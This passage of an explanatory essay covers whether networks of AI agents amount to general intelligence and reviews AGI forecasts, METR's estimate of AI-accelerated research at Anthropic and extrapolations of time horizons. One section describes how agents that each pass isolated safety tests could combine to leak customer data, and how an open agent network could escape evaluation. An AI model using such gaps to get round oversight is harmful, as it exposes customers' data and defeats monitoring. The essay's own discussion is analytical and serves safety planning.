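Every agent is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The group can avoid this by settling the first two questions and reasoning from those answers. It will then recommend entering Italy even though two of its three members disagree, so the recommendation is in a sense the group's own. An orchestrator that recorded settled findings and reasoned from them would work similarly.

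The service system could meet List and Pettit's conditions if all its agents worked towards the same goals and from the same record of each customer's case. An open network, in which agents from many companies buy services from each other, probably could not. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a network to a financial market, where prices coordinate people who each pursue their own interests. They write that AGI in this kind of economy would be a "state of affairs" and not an entity. The network might be able to do almost anything without having desires or beliefs of its own.

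### Reasons for doubt

Many products would not meet the conditions either, because their agents share so little information. One agent at the bank might promise a customer a refund that another refuses an hour later. Human departments make the same mistake, so a few contradictions are weak evidence against a system. But if they were routine, it would be hard to say what the system as a whole believed about the customer.

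Chollet's argument raises a different doubt, about where a team's generality comes from. If engineers add a specialist whenever the bank has a new kind of work, the system can do more, but the engineers are doing the adapting. In Anthropic's 2025 team of research agents, people wrote many of the rules for dividing up the work. This objection gets weaker as agents learn to organise themselves. Evans and colleagues already describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem, and combine the results.

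People can also fill gaps without anyone counting their work. Morris and colleagues put systems such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in which software passes tasks to human workers, in a separate category called General Non-AI. To a buyer, such a service can look like a very capable machine. Mollick's projects were far more automated, but it was he who judged the first website dull. He also thought he could make a real attempt at Fable's business if a person put in a few hours a week. Those hours would be a small share of the labour, but they might decide whether the business survives.

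Evans and colleagues would not see this as a defect. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from mixed groups, in which one person may direct many agents or one AI may serve many people. Bratton and colleagues also describe a network of AI agents and people. Including people makes their account more plausible, since such groups already exist, but it only weakly supports the claim that a team of agents could replace those people.

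A network can have general capability without being a single intelligence. An employer mostly needs to know about the capability. Someone who wants to predict what the network will do, or decide who should answer for it, has more reason to ask whether it is also a single agent with one set of goals.

### An unfamiliar job

The most useful test would give the system a job its developers had not prepared it for. No existing measure quite does this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the test by Hendrycks and colleagues measures coverage of many abilities but does not require a system to transfer them to new conditions.

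An independent group could draw jobs at random from a long list of desk jobs that people can learn in about two months. The developers would hand over the system before the draw and could not then add agents, rewrite instructions or train it further, though the system could do these things itself. It would get the same introduction as a new employee and could ask colleagues the same kinds of questions, and the testers would record every answer and correction. Educated adults new to each job would do the same work with the same tools.

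The test should last the full two months, because the rate of improvement matters as much as the final result. A system that made the same mistakes in week eight as in week one would have shown prior knowledge but little learning. Models' training data covers nearly every occupation, so testers should favour workplaces with unusual local rules, such as a company where sales and finance count bikes differently.

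Even a small number of jobs would make an informative test. A system that could do only half of the occupations on the list would have a 3% chance of passing all of five chosen at random. A system that could do 70% of them would have about the same chance of passing all of ten. Testing the best single agent on the same jobs with the same budget would show whether the team was needed.

The service system would fail unless it could turn itself into a different kind of system. The office system might pass, and if it did, it would have a good claim to be general, whether it consisted of one agent or a thousand. Nobody has run such a test on a team of agents. Epoch came closest by giving single models a new employee's context, but each model had only one attempt at each task. Mollick's keyboard is encouraging evidence from an unfamiliar task, but a task with a clear goal is much easier than a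 job.

### What depends on the answer

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that very little depends on whether a system is called AGI. When a country builds a nuclear weapon, the explosion proves it, and world politics changes immediately. AGI has no such obvious threshold, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not in itself change anything for businesses or policymakers. Industries would still need years to adapt. This seems right for the bank, because calling a system AGI doesn't help it decide whether the system can handle its customers.

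The choice of comparison can still cause confusion. *From AGI to ASI* describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. A network of 10,000 agents might easily outperform one educated adult, and so seem well past AGI, yet still be far less capable than a company with 10,000 employees.

The possibility of a general network matters most for safety testing. Developers usually test a model or a product by itself. Suppose one agent at the bank can read customers' records but cannot send messages, while another can send messages but cannot see the records. Both pass the test because neither can leak a customer's details alone, but the two together could leak them. This problem can arise long before anything qualifies as AGI, and the bank can deal with it by testing the whole department.

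Nobody can test an open network in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI could emerge among agents from many developers without anyone recognising it, because there might be no single system to evaluate and no clear moment when it arrived. It could also be hard to establish who was responsible for harm that many agents contributed to. They suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. Whoever did this monitoring would need to see messages between different companies' agents.

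## When do forecasters expect such systems, and how accurate have they been?

In November 2023, Miessler gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 90% chance by the end of 2028, and said even 90% might be too low. The first date has passed, but whether he was right depends on which of his definitions of AGI is used.

In that essay, AGI only had to replace one average knowledge worker, and the lowest level of Miessler's 2024 scale allows it frequent mistakes. A lenient judge could argue that agents met this standard in 2025. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recalls Anthropic saying late that year that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole Slack-style app. But building an app is only one task, and Miessler didn't announce that AGI had probably arrived until July 2026.

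The forecast clearly failed under his stricter August 2023 definition, which covered any intellectual task. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed nearly all of the freelance projects.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Miessler's 60% scores 0.16 with the lenient judge and 0.36 under the stricter definition, so it beats always saying 50% only with the lenient judge. A single miss at 60% is weak evidence about his judgement, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses 40% of such forecasts. His original numbers imply that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, it still had a 75% chance of arriving in the next three years.

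### Too slow on tests, too early on jobs

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

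| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
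| AI solves an open problem on the scale of a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller on a chart.

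Cotra made a similar mistake about time horizons. On January 14, 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. That forecast implied about 2.3 doublings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, accounted for more than half of them. By March 5 she was guessing over 100 hours, though she doubted METR could build tasks long enough to check.

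The record on jobs is different. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and so far they have been right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct but asks where the job losses and growth are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September, and only one had come true. Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 was one of the four misses.

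Five predictions is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones, which tend to be bold. Still, its results don't conflict with Todd's, because test scores rose faster than most people expected, while agents took over jobs later than the boldest forecasters predicted. Miessler's forecast is about a job, so forecasters' record of underestimating test scores is only weak evidence that his dates were too late.

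### The event behind each date

The AI Futures Project, a research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

They expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, which is roughly when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

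The second milestone requires far more capability than Miessler's average worker has. Anyone who gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2027 should therefore give his version of AGI at least the same chance. The same doesn't follow for the first milestone, because a system could be superb at AI research and still be unable to do an office administrator's work.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" system was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for the first general system was November 8, 2030. Unlike the AI Futures Project's milestones, both questions require the system to pass specific tests. The tests for the weaker version include a Turing test and the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and those for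 the stronger one include assembling a model car from written instructions. The system also has to be unified, which rules out a set of specialised programs put together for the tests. A well-integrated team of agents that could explain its own work might qualify, but the bank's forty separate products would not.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Would a team of agents count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miessler | Replaces one average knowledge worker | 90% by the end of 2028 | Yes, and he expects a team to get there first |
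| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 | Only if it works as a unified system |
| Metaculus | General AI | Median November 2030 | Only if it works as a unified system |

Only Miessler's forecast is specifically about a system of agents. Cotra discusses whether manager agents could divide long projects among worker agents, but she gives no date. The other forecasters would also count a team of agents, but they don't say how likely a team is to arrive before a single agent that could do the same work, so their dates can't show whether the patchwork hypothesis is right.

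### Dates that keep moving

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times in a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had used a new model to move its forecasts for automated coding into the 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

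By April, forecast dates were getting earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

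Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and moving in both directions is better than always moving the date back. But the November dates are less than a month old and depend heavily on one report about one company, which matters to anyone planning around them. The Metaculus medians have moved less, and in the other direction. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved from December 11, 2026 to a date about nine months later. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from April 4, 2030 to a date about seven months later. The July medians came before the report that changed Lifland's mind.

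Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people overreacted to that report. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

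### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

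METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how it analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate for Anthropic alone may be higher because Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

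Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, according to Rodriguez, but for a different reason. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the trend line includes that jump, the remaining acceleration is smaller. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were only the part left visible. He may be right, but then outsiders have to trust evidence they can't see. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

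Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold of two years' worth of progress in a single year. Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed that threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its pace. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, whereas the analysis by Imas and Garicano that Naam cites attributes much of it to spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow faster. If spending was the main cause, progress could slow when spending slows, whereas an acceleration caused by AI could produce better AI that speeds up progress further.

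Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's figures by counting roughly 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Using Ord's figure of 1.4 with the same share for AI would give only 1.3, which, according to Mowshowitz, is at the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected for 2026. If METR's 1.9 is right but AI caused only half of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.45. A modest disagreement about a partly redacted report could therefore determine whether the speed-up was startling or close to what some experts already expected.

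Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods draw on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. One method extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and another how much employees say AI speeds up their work.

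### One trend, very different dates

A simple extrapolation shows how much the assumed pace matters. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting point)

On METR's benchmark, the best 80% horizon was about four hours in April 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. The table uses METR's newest doubling time, 3.6 months, and its older estimate of seven months. The second row starts from 16 minutes instead, which is Naam's figure for the research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents in October.

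| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, 4 hours | December 2028 | July 2031 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 16 minutes | August 2030 | April 2034 |

Changing the doubling time moves the date by more than two and a half years in the first row and by almost four in the second. Going back to Kokotajlo's earlier requirement of three years would add only about six months at the faster pace and 11 at the slower one.

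Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His stronger objection is that horizons in real work are also growing more slowly. The earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates put its 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of nearly two years. At that rate, agents would not reach a one-year horizon until about 2050. That date is not a credible forecast, because it rests on two estimates and OpenAI's researchers kept giving agents harder tasks. But the calculation shows that the dispute over real-world growth matters far more than the choice between METR's two trends.

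The doubling time may also not stay steady. It would shorten if AI sped up research and lengthen if chips or money ran short. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: no one knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

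A team of agents could make the required horizon much shorter. In Cotra's extreme case, 80 hours would be enough for software projects of any size. Starting from four hours on METR's benchmark, agents would reach an 80% horizon of 80 hours in August 2027 at the faster pace and October 2028 at the slower one. Those dates are 16 and 33 months earlier than the dates for a single agent that does a year's work alone. Cotra has doubts about the extreme case, so these differences are better read as the most time that good teamwork could save.
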